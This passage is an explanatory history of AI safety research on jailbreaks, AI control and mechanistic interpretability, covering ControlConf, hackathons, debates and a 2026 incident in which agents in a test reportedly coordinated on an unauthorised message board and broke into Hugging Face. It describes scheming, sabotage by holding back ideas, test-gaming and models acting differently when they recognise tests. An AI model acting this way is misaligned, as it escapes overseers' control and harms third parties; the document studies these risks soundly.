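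By 2026 language models were central to robustness research. That July, ICML's main programme included the session *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks*. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A June meeting on AI security, whose programme is on a Stanford website, had a session with talks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Edoardo Debenedetti, one of RobustBench's creators, chaired the session. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, uses a paper on prompt injection as its example of the topic "Security of ML". The 2025 programme of AISec, an ACM workshop, lists a keynote on securing AI agents, and the IEEE list of security workshops for 2027 includes one on secure agents.

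Calls for papers changed less than programmes. The IEEE call for SaTML 2026 lists attacks, defences, privacy and fairness among its topics, but not language models. Work on images also continued. A 2023 computer vision workshop included a paper on attacks that use bright reflections, a more physical threat than small changes to pixel values (CVF, *Workshop on Adversarial Robustness in the Real World*, 2023). A page at Waseda University (2026) extends a list of papers on adversarial examples that Carlini used to maintain. It adds 2,806 papers from a single year to the original 13,697, and the top entries for August 2026 concern traffic signs, compressed networks and other familiar subjects. A program selects the new papers by their resemblance to the old list, which favours older topics, but many researchers were clearly still working on the old problems.

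### Problems that are harder to measure

The move to language models provided the practical systems that Carlini had asked for in the 2022 talk. Carlini later co-wrote *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the deep learning and security workshop. It argued that the new problems are less clearly defined than the old one, harder to solve, and harder to evaluate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues feared that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress.

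| | Small changes to pictures | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel value by up to 8/255 | Write almost anything; in some studies, retrain the model |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which people may judge differently |
| Finding the worst case | Automatic search beats people | People still beat automatic search (as of 2025) |
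| What researchers can examine | The whole network | Often a commercial product that changes without notice |

The first two rows cause the most trouble. Without a limit on the attacker, two research groups can test the same defence against quite different attacks, so their results don't show whether it is better than another defence. Some attacks are also trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful text that the user already had.

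Paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether the answers are harmful. These judges make mistakes, and a defence that uses the same judge to block answers will miss the same harmful ones. Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and the judge recognises 150. The defence will block those 150, and the researchers will report that no attack succeeded, although 50 harmful answers got through. A defence can also get a perfect score by refusing every request, so researchers need to measure usefulness too, which is hard because people want many different things from a chatbot.

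Rando and colleagues set out several objections to their view. Some researchers think the new problems are harder because they are real, which would make the difficulty a sign of progress. Others consider jailbreaks simpler in principle, since a model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must label every picture correctly. A company may also be satisfied with layers of protection that stop most attacks. These are reasonable grounds for working on language models, but none of them helps a researcher determine whether this year's defence is better than last year's.

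Part of the measurement problem comes from researchers' habits, and shared tools can fix that part. *Jailbreak Foundry*, a paper in the 2026 ICML session, reports that robustness estimates go out of date and are difficult to compare because researchers use different prompts, software and judges. It presents a system that turns published jailbreaks into programs and runs them all under the same conditions, similar to what RobustBench did for images. This makes results easier to compare, but researchers must still decide which answers are harmful and what an attacker is allowed to do.

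The experience with language models complicates the complaint that robustness research was locked in to small perturbations. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this persistence a correctable mistake only if researchers could have reached something better and did not. Gilmer and colleagues had described more realistic attackers, but they had no test for them that was as easy to run and repeat as the norm ball. A new kind of product later drew many researchers away from the old problem, and they lost their best means of measuring progress. This suggests that they had stayed partly because the old problem let them measure progress well, and not only because of habit and reviewers' expectations.

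Rando and colleagues asked authors to say whether a paper is about a real security risk or about scientific understanding. For a real risk, a convincing demonstration can be worth publishing even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommended smaller, formally defined problems modeled on the small-perturbation problem, though they did not recommend going back to research on images.

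## AI control from first paper to second conference, 2023 to 2026

AI control began at a single organisation, Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In December 2023 it released the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, and a month later it set out the wider argument in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. Both dealt with scheming, in which a model behaves well in training and testing so that it can gain power later.

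### A framing without a venue

Redwood distinguished two defences against a scheming model. Alignment ensures that the model isn't scheming, and control ensures that it could not defeat the safeguards even if it were. A catastrophe happens only if both fail. If there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would defeat the safeguards, the overall risk is 2%, and halving either number halves the risk. Redwood thought that researchers had often confused the two and neglected control as a result.

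Control also looked easier to test than alignment. A scheming model would behave well whenever it detected signs of a test, so good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment. Redwood proposed assuming the worst about a model's aims and testing only what it was able to do. Human testers look for ways the model could cause a disaster despite the safeguards. If they are at least as good at this as the model and find none, the model would presumably fail too. Redwood compared this with computer security, where careful companies plan for the possibility that some employees work for an attacker because they cannot rule it out.

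This was already a full problem framing, with an assumption (the model may be scheming), a standard of success (no catastrophe before the developer catches the model) and stated limits. Redwood made its case only for the first AIs capable enough to help reduce the risk from later ones. It expected these safeguards to fail against much more capable models, because the people and weaker models doing the checking would be too far behind. It also warned that if testing indicated a chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, the real figure would probably be 5% to 20%, since testers miss things. Within these limits, Redwood thought AI companies could reach an acceptable standard without any fundamental breakthrough.

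There were no meetings on control when Redwood published this, and Redwood knew of no research besides its own that tested safeguards in this way. But the January post thanks 29 people by name for comments on drafts and other discussions. Of these, Fabien Roger and Aryan Bhatt spoke at the first conference on control 14 months later, Joshua Clymer took part in a public conversation there, and Ajeya Cotra spoke at the second conference.

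### The 2024 dialogue

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the December paper with Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, debated a sceptic of AI control in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). The sceptic listed six ways work on control could go wrong, and Greenblatt responded to each.

| Objection | Greenblatt's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a concrete plan for using slightly superhuman AIs to make real progress on alignment | Developers need such a plan and should start on the work themselves |
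| Companies will mainly use controlled AIs to build more capable ones | This could make control research harmful on balance, but it is no argument against companies using control |
| An AI may pursue its own aims far more competently than it does anything people ask of it | This could be a serious problem, especially with vastly superhuman abilities |
| Training a model against deception will make it better at deceiving | This probably matters little, since developers can avoid training the model in that way |
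| Scheming AIs will have a reason to make people think less clearly about alignment | This is a serious concern, but AIs would find it hard to do consistently |
| Later AIs may learn and think so differently that nobody can be confident of controlling them | This is a serious concern, though control should be roughly possible unless developers are unlucky |

On the second objection, Greenblatt argued that stopping an AI from escaping does not obviously help anyone build a more capable one, but he agreed that research which only makes AIs more useful is worth less than it seems. He also thought that severe limits on building larger models would be better still, if governments and companies could agree on them. Redwood had chosen the word "control" partly because it suggests that people must stay vigilant. Greenblatt feared that a company whose staff confused control with alignment would relax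 once its safeguards seemed to work.

Other people wanted a large shift towards control. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu guessed that the best split of researchers between alignment and control was close to half and half. He therefore estimated that an alignment researcher reading the post had about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching to control.

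### Wentworth's case that control targets the wrong risk

The alignment researcher John Wentworth published the best-known objection, *The Case Against AI Control Research*, in January 2025, two months before the first conference. In Wentworth's simplified model, companies first build AI of roughly human ability that can do useful research, then build superintelligence, which is far more capable and dangerous. The early AI's main job is to help people work out how to align superintelligence before anyone builds it.

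Wentworth expected the early AI to fail at this job without scheming. It would produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Researchers would struggle to notice, because they could not safely build a superintelligence to check the answer. The company would believe that it had solved the problem and go ahead. Control would not help, since the early AI would not be trying to defeat any safeguard. Wentworth also doubted that control methods, or most current alignment research, would carry over to superintelligence.

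As an invented example, suppose scheming by early AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, which is within the range that Wentworth called sensible, and superintelligence has a 60% chance of doing so if the world survives until then. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Removing the early risk entirely through control would raise this only to 40%, while other research that reduced the later risk from 60% to 50% would raise it to 45%.

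Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but that they did not justify giving it less than about 20% of all safety research. Shlegeris thought that preventing early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly valuable, and put some of the burden of proof on anyone who thought the problem could be ignored. The invented numbers are compatible with this view. If control took one year to gain its 4 percentage points and the other research took five years to gain its 9, control would gain more per year. The two stages are also connected, because a scheming AI that sabotaged alignment research would raise the later risk too. But Shlegeris acknowledged not having published a detailed estimate of how much control was worth.

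Shlegeris also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, but Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem was technically simpler. Robustness researchers had made a similar simplification by concentrating on small changes to pictures, although Redwood was open about its own early on. Another participant objected that companies would also use any such method to speed up work on superintelligence. Shlegeris answered that this applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control had never been meant as a complete plan.

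About eight months later, Wentworth added that neither of them had argued the central question of whether scheming in early AI is likely and hard to fix compared with other problems. This is a fair description of the exchange. The first conference on control had already taken place by then, so its organisers did not wait for critics to agree that control addressed the right problem.

### London, March 2025

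Shlegeris also wanted an audience outside AI safety. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (February 2025), Shlegeris presented AIs as possible insider threats, a familiar problem for anyone who protects a company from its own employees. The security workshops on adversarial learning had failed to reach many of the people who later worked on images. Control researchers, by contrast, started with a comparison from security and invited security specialists to their first conference.

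That conference, ControlConf, took place in Marylebone, London, on 27 and 28 March 2025. Its organisers were Redwood; FAR.AI, a safety research organisation; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The organisers later gave the date as February 2025 in *Announcing ControlConf 2026*, but the event page, *London ControlConf 2025*, and Luthien, a group that attended, both give the March dates.

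According to the event page, the organisers wanted to coordinate research, bring newcomers up to date and involve people from policy and information security. Their examples of strategic questions were how ambitious control should be and which research was most pressing. They did not ask whether control was a good framing, although Wentworth's objection was only two months old.

FAR.AI's *London ControlConf 2025* (2025) lists 19 sessions and identifies four speakers from large AI companies, two at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Many of the speakers came from small research groups and training programmes. Roger, who worked at Anthropic, discussed what would help companies use control in their products and what would prevent them from doing so. Tomek Korbak of the UK institute spoke about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Vivek Hebbar discussed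 sabotage made up of many small acts, such as an AI holding back its best research ideas.

A few sessions went beyond the main subject. Steve Kelly, a former FBI special agent, described how national security agencies vet and monitor their staff. Simon Mylius of the Centre for the Governance of AI presented a safety analysis method from other high-risk industries. Kathleen Finlinson, a co-founder of Eleos Research, argued that developers should balance control with cooperation because advanced AI systems may eventually deserve moral consideration. Greenblatt had raised a related worry in the 2024 dialogue, calling it "decently evil" to use AIs that really do not want to work for people.

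### Berkeley, April 2026

The second ControlConf took place thirteen months later, near Redwood's home.

| | London | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 27 and 28 March 2025 | 18 and 19 April 2026 |
| Organisers | Redwood, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute | Redwood and FAR.AI |
| Attendance | not reported | 200 |
| Admission | not reported | by application |
| Leading AI companies among the named speakers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI |

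The conference's growth rate is unknown because there is no figure for London. The UK institute was no longer an organiser, but one of its researchers, Asa Cooper Stickland, spoke in Berkeley. Bhatt and Alex Mallen of Redwood were on both conferences' programmes. People had to apply to attend, so the organisers had a direct say in who came, unlike those of an open workshop. The conference organisers also advertised a separate one-day workshop on forecasts and threat models, scheduled for the day before the conference.

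*Berkeley ControlConf 2026* repeats the three objectives from London almost word for word, with the same two strategic questions. The argument for control was also much the same. In announcing the conference, the organisers praised control because it let researchers discuss what AIs will be able to do without first settling which aims training tends to produce. A reader objected that training also produces abilities, so questions about abilities and aims are harder to separate than this suggests.

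The programme changed more than the aims. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, describes two additions that matter for how the problem is framed: models that misbehave without scheming, and evaluation by outsiders.

Mallen's talk was about AIs that mostly want to score well on the task in front of them, which Mallen called "fitness seekers". Such an AI has no long-term plan, and people may be able to satisfy it with few resources. It can still be dangerous if its aims drift while people are using it, if somebody manipulates it, or if it becomes capable enough to take over directly. Mallen also listed sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check, which is very close to the failure Wentworth had described fifteen months earlier. Wentworth's critique may have influenced Mallen's list, or researchers may have seen a lot of sloppy work from AI by then.

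Several speakers addressed how people outside a company could judge its safeguards. Cotra, by then at the nonprofit evaluator METR, discussed third-party evaluations. Cotra's colleague David Rein described spending three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, with substantial access to staff and equipment. Tanya Verma, a co-founder of the company Tinfoil, argued that internal safeguards are not enough and presented technology that could let outsiders audit a laboratory without seeing its confidential work. None of the session titles in London had been about outside evaluation.

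The summary also reports a hypothesis from the opening talk that the main obstacle is companies' limited willingness to give up capability for safety, rather than a lack of safety techniques. If so, another technical paper will help less than changing companies' incentives, over which a conference of researchers has only limited influence.

Speakers had to choose between working on present risks and preparing for later ones. Several talks used a forecast with a one-in-four chance that AI will automate coding by mid-2028 and greatly exceed general human ability by mid-2029. Nearly all keynote speakers agreed that most of the risk lies in the future. But most of the misbehaviour companies were finding in 2026 did not involve scheming, so safeguards that worked on it might not work against a scheming model. Bhatt warned that many current techniques would become obsolete if models began to reason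 or learn differently, as the sceptic had also argued in 2024.

### Hackathons and shared test environments

Most people at ControlConf already knew the subject. To recruit others, its organisers helped run hackathons. The first began immediately after the London conference, according to Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon 2025 at LISA*. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, held it with Redwood and the UK institute. Entrants needed no experience of control and competed for $2,000 in prizes.

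Apart and Redwood held a second edition from 20 to 22 March 2026, four weeks before the Berkeley conference. The prize money was again $2,000, half of which went to the winning team, but Apart listed a fully funded trip to ControlConf first among the prizes. The trip gave the winners a place at a conference that otherwise selected participants from applications, and a chance to meet possible employers and collaborators. Bhatt gave the keynote at the March event, and Rogan Inglis of the UK institute introduced one of the test environments.

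This event was much larger than the conference. Apart Research's *AI Control Q&A* lists 661 people for a single online session, and the event directory AI Safety Tracker gives totals of over 700 participants and 126 projects. Online registration is free, so these figures are a better measure of curiosity than of how many people went on to work on control. But even a small fraction of 700 would be a large addition to a field whose main conference has 200 people.

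The hackathons also spread shared tests. Entrants in both years used ControlArena, a free software library that the UK institute and Redwood built for control experiments. By March 2026 it had 14 settings, according to *AI Control Hackathon*, the page for a group taking part at the University of Warwick. Entrants that year could also use SHADE-Arena, another environment. Students could therefore start from existing code and compare their results with other people's, as students of image robustness could after Mądry's laboratory published its challenges.

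Control researchers built these environments for their own problem, whereas fairness researchers had inherited the Adult and German Credit datasets from people with other purposes. That should spare control researchers some of the faults of reusing unsuitable data. But Redwood both defined the problem and helped to write the test, so ControlArena may share any gaps in Redwood's framing. There was little sign of lock-in by mid-2026. The organisers of a third hackathon that June described LinuxArena as the largest control environment for software engineering and asked entrants to extend it, so researchers were still switching easily to newer tests.

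### A workshop on whether control is possible

Between the two ControlConfs, another group of researchers held the Limits to Control workshop at the University of Louisville, Kentucky, from 11 to 13 June 2025. The announced participants included Roman Yampolskiy, Anders Sandberg and Forrest Landry. Redwood had argued that companies could control early AI systems with substantial effort, but the Louisville organisers considered it unproven that humans could keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI. They wanted to find limits that engineering could not remove because they follow from physics or from how a system handles information.

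The two groups also used the word "control" differently. At Redwood it meant safeguards for a particular model over a limited period, whereas in Louisville it meant keeping the effects of AI within the conditions humans need to survive, over the long term and for systems that maintain themselves without people. The positions are compatible in principle, since Redwood also expected its safeguards to fail against sufficiently powerful models, but they lead to different research. A Redwood researcher tries to improve a safeguard and measures the result, while a researcher looking for fundamental limits tries to prove that no safeguard can work, so a shared test environment is of little use.

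The organisers planned a small, open-ended workshop with talks, whiteboard sessions and group discussion. Most participants had to pay for their own travel, although the workshop had a grant offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The organisers hoped to produce a list of open questions and perhaps a summary report. They offered no software, contest or prize that would have let a newcomer start work immediately.

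A year later, the workshop's host, Horizon Omega, co-organised the June 2026 hackathon, held in Montreal and online. The task, which followed Redwood's framing, was to get useful work from an AI that might be trying to subvert its safeguards. According to Horizon Omega's *AI Control Hackathon 2026 retrospective*, about 50 people took part and formed eight teams. Redwood supplied infrastructure, credits for using AI models, $1,100 in prize money and help with judging. The retrospective traces the field to the paper by Greenblatt and Shlegeris.

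Horizon Omega may well have remained interested in fundamental limits, but the hackathon illustrates an advantage of the more practical framing. An organisation that wanted to run an event on control in 2026 could get tests, money and judges from Redwood, but would have had to find these elsewhere for another event on fundamental limits.

### What changed the agenda in 2026

Control researchers became more interested in outside evaluation and in models that misbehave without scheming. The Berkeley conference, AI companies' use of control, and a series of incidents that summer could explain this change.

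The conference is the least likely source of interest in these two topics, because its organisers were interested in both before anybody arrived in Berkeley. In their announcement, they asked how well external auditors could judge companies' safeguards, and how far researchers should apply control to models whose bad motives do not amount to scheming. The meeting gave the topics a larger audience and some prestige, and may have persuaded participants to work on them.

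Companies adopted AI control early enough to have influenced the field. FAR.AI's summary describes control in early 2025 as scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at the UK institute and Anthropic. A year later, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents. It had not observed scheming but was finding other kinds of misbehaviour, and this is a good reason to study models that don't scheme. Anthropic and Meta had begun to publish tests of whether their models could carry out sabotage unnoticed, and Anthropic had let Rein, an outsider, examine its monitoring.

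FAR.AI co-hosted the conference, so it had an interest in presenting control as a success, but the examples are specific and don't depend on its opinion of the field. A more serious problem is that improving AI agents may have driven both adoption and research. The organisers listed much better agents first among the changes since London. Companies had more reason to monitor agents that could do real work, and researchers would have noticed more misbehaviour in them even without the companies' reports.

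The incidents came too late to influence the Berkeley programme, but they brought AI control much wider attention. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of September, AI companies had made one alarming announcement after another, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

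OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. According to METR (2026), OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its offices and later invited the investigators back twice. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations. One investigator wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

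Nobody had described outside evaluation on this scale in Berkeley. The idea was not new, since METR staff had already examined Anthropic's safeguards and spoken about it at the conference. The incident probably got METR and Redwood access to OpenAI's records sooner than argument alone would have. Their staff also ran a three-week test of OpenAI's own monitoring, listed by Redwood Research, that largely followed the pattern of Rein's work at Anthropic.

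The break-in also fitted the broader framing better than the original one. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored, so they resembled Mallen's fitness seekers more than a model that patiently conceals a plan to take power. Redwood Research has argued for extending control tests to fitness seekers, since the usual idea of scheming leaves out many of the ways a model could be hostile. Mallen had made the distinction three months before the incident gave researchers a prominent example.

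People outside the field drew different conclusions. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. The researchers interviewed for *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) thought that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took a middle position, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the break-in and that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

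Kapoor and Narayanan do not share the usual assumptions of AI safety researchers, so their support is evidence that control appeals to people with no stake in the field. But they define AI control as security for AI agents, without Redwood's assumption that the model may be scheming. If this looser meaning spreads, a company could claim to practise control because it has good passwords and isolated computers, even if nobody has checked whether a hostile model could get past them.

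OpenAI responded with steps on both sides of Redwood's distinction, announcing work on security, monitoring and alignment in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In a podcast described by Redwood Research, Redwood's staff discussed why control measures had failed to catch the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan thought OpenAI had neglected methods it could have used, which fits the hypothesis from the opening talk in Berkeley. On that view, the incident changed companies' willingness to use control more than it changed what researchers knew about control.

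### Control compared with the older fields at the same age

Control got its own meeting much sooner than the older fields did.

| | Adversarial learning | Fairness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | 2004 | 2008 | December 2023 |
| First meeting described here | 2007 | 2014 | March 2025 |
| Time between them | about 3 years | about 6 years | 15 months |
| Shared tests when the first meeting took place | few that worked across applications | public datasets collected for other purposes | purpose-built environments |

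Redwood already had staff, readers and partners in government and industry, so it could organise a conference before many independent groups existed. The short gap is therefore not evidence that researchers took up control more readily. Pedreschi and colleagues had no comparable organisation supporting them in 2008. The companies that build the models studied in control research were also easy to identify, and they employed some of the researchers.

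Redwood's role in AI control has no close parallel in machine learning fairness or adversarial robustness. Its staff wrote the first paper, and the organisation co-hosted both conferences, helped build a main test environment, co-organised two hackathons and sponsored a third. In 2026 its chief scientist also helped investigate the field's most important incident. In machine learning fairness, Hardt also helped write an early definition before founding the workshops, but the earlier data mining researchers joined from the second meeting onwards. The security workshops of 2007 to 2012 had several centres, including Berkeley, Cagliari and Laskov's group in Germany.

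ControlConf influenced academic prestige less than Redwood influenced the field. FAR.AI published recordings of the talks, but control researchers still sought recognition for their papers elsewhere. Redwood, for example, advertises its first control paper as an oral presentation at ICML. Robustness researchers had likewise preferred to publish their best-known defences at general conferences.

Serious criticism also came earlier in control than in the other two fields. Gilmer and colleagues published their objections to small perturbations more than four years after Szegedy's paper, and Selbst and colleagues described the five traps more than four years after the first fairness workshop. The six objections to control appeared within about a year, and Wentworth's critique appeared before the first control conference, partly because the field's founders wrote on internet forums, where readers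 can reply the same day. By the second conference, control researchers had also moved beyond their original assumption about scheming, while robustness researchers kept their leaderboards centred on small perturbations for years after the criticism.

The closest parallel is with fairness, where an outside event also gave a small community a famous example shortly after it had begun to meet. ProPublica published its COMPAS investigation 17 months after the first fairness workshop, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a little over 15 months after the London ControlConf. ProPublica released its data, so outsiders could check the figures within months. OpenAI, however, owned the evidence about its agents and asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Other control researchers have to rely on what those three organisations decided to publish.

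## Interpretability and other alignment subfields that now have meetings

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks' behavior by examining their internal workings, has a more complicated history than AI control. By 2021, two groups of researchers were asking nearly the same questions about language models. One group already had a popular workshop, and the other eventually founded its own.

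### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

People in the field disagree about what its name covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguished four uses:

- *Narrow technical.* Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning the internal steps that produce its output.
- *Broad technical.* Any research that describes a network's internals.
- *Narrow cultural.* Any research by members of one community, which formed around AI safety.
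- *Broad cultural.* All research on interpreting AI models.

For example, a language model given "ABABA" can predict that "B" comes next. One explanation involves attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads locate an earlier "A", and others identify what followed it. This explanation meets the narrow technical definition if researchers have intervened on the heads, for instance by switching them off, and seen the prediction change. If they have only noticed that the heads are active when text repeats, it meets the broad definition. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. This explanation would fail that standard because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

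The cultural meanings of "mechanistic" depend on who did the work. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Nanda classed activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic. But Nanda did not apply the label to the paper that the guide credited with the technique. When people use the label this way, a reader learns who wrote a paper but little about its methods.

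Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on image classifiers. Most interpretability research on images then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision, and Olah wanted to distinguish this from work that traced the computation itself. Mechanistic researchers have since adopted the gradient methods behind saliency maps, so the original contrast has largely disappeared.

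### Two communities and the cost of the split

The older community worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, and was analysing neural language models by 2016. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. ACL added a track on the topic to its main conference in 2020.

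The newer community began studying language models in 2021, when Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, switched to them from images. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many others joined from outside NLP or even machine learning because they believed AI might threaten human existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI safety. Some people in AI safety opposed academic publication because they thought the findings could help companies build more dangerous models. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

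The newcomers therefore repeated some earlier work. Two groups had used activation patching on neural networks in 2020, two years before the paper that Nanda credited. Probing is another example. Researchers train a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal state. NLP researchers had found that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, and had responded by developing better baselines and simpler probes. Yet similar criticisms apply to several later mechanistic methods. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained publicly that one new paper left out about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

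Most of the evidence for the disputes over credit comes from social media posts. Saphra and Wiegreffe did not count duplicated papers or estimate how much time researchers had lost. Both had published in the older tradition, so they had an interest in seeing it credited. But they also credited the newcomers with the field's popularity, and the specific precedents are easy to check.

BlackboxNLP was not small, unlike the security workshops that deep learning researchers overlooked, so its work was more likely missed because people read different things. At ICML in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The language model readings in popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability also started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could follow a tutorial carefully without encountering the older work.

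BlackboxNLP tried to bring the groups together. Belinkov asked mechanistic researchers to submit papers, and the 2023 workshop held a panel with some of them. Nanda, a panellist, conceded that mechanistic researchers had not engaged with the specialised NLP venues. They still preferred general machine learning conferences and their own new workshops, partly because ACL's rules on preprints, which it later changed, had put them off.

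### Three workshops in two years

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a general machine learning conference took place at ICML in Vienna in July 2024. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy, which is probably accurate.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted 93 papers. It was non-archival and open to anyone registered for ICML's workshops, though the evening social was by invitation only. The seven organisers included Nanda, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Atticus Geiger, a co-author of one of the 2020 papers on activation patching. They wrote that industry and academia were working in separate circles and using different terms, and they put Saphra on the panel. They offered $1,750 in prizes. Saarland University proudly announced a $500 second prize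 in *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024), so an award there carried some prestige.

Much of the workshop's agenda came from Anthropic. One of its six main topics was superposition, in which a network appears to represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) had already made superposition the focus of the company's research. Later that year Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features, and many other researchers began working on them. The organisers wrote that they were particularly excited about work building on these results. But they also asked whether circuits and features were the right way to think about models, and whether the field's methods could beat simpler ones in a "fair fight".

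The workshop's definition of the field became broader in 2025. The first call described the field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms, which is close to the narrow technical meaning. For the second workshop, at NeurIPS in December 2025, Nanda wrote on behalf of the organisers to invite papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). This is nearly the broad technical meaning, and a reminder in August promised an "expansive view" of what would count. Over 600 people attended the second workshop.

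Other meetings divided up the subject. The organisers of the Actionable Interpretability Workshop (2025), held at ICML, asked for practical applications and comparisons with alternatives such as prompting. Tegmark opened the programme of the New England series, NEMI (2024). *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a listing on the funding platform Manifund, argued that the shift to language had left a gap in research on vision models, where the term "mechanistic interpretability" had originated.

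The third workshop in the main series took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. The organisers' call, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), welcomed work at any stage, including papers already accepted to ICML's main conference. Researchers with accepted papers did not need the workshop for a publication. It was mainly a place to meet, which in Lampel and Meyer's terms is a weak mandate. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that they had designed the programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches".

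### The pragmatic and the ambitious approach

Ambitious researchers want to fully understand how a neural network works. Nanda said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that this vision was probably dead, although the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around 1 December 2025. Nanda presented the same material in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

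The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests showed the rate of misaligned behaviour falling to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal state on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a "steering vector", a direction that roughly represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model was running, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The method made the tests informative again, even though the researchers understood little else about what was happening inside the model.

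The Google DeepMind team recommends starting with a real goal and choosing a proxy task that can be measured on current models and should track progress towards that goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. They can also explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then look for a proxy task to check what they think they have learned. If they cannot find one, they should move on.

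This advice came partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a long list of candidate features. The team spent much of 2024 on the technique and measured how accurately different versions reconstructed the original state from a given number of entries. The accuracy improved, but the team could not tell how small the remaining error had to be, or what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few of these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided they did not justify the field's level of investment.

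*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by someone who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, appeared within about a week and gave two arguments for fully understanding models. First, full understanding would help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example to tell whether a well-behaved model is scheming. Second, future models may differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

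The author also denied that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can test a proposed circuit, the part of a network thought to produce a behaviour, by replacing everything outside it with average values and checking whether the behaviour remains. A circuit that researchers found in 2022 for one simple behaviour had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The author's group had explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it had trained new models specifically to be simple inside, and had not yet shown that the approach works on existing ones.

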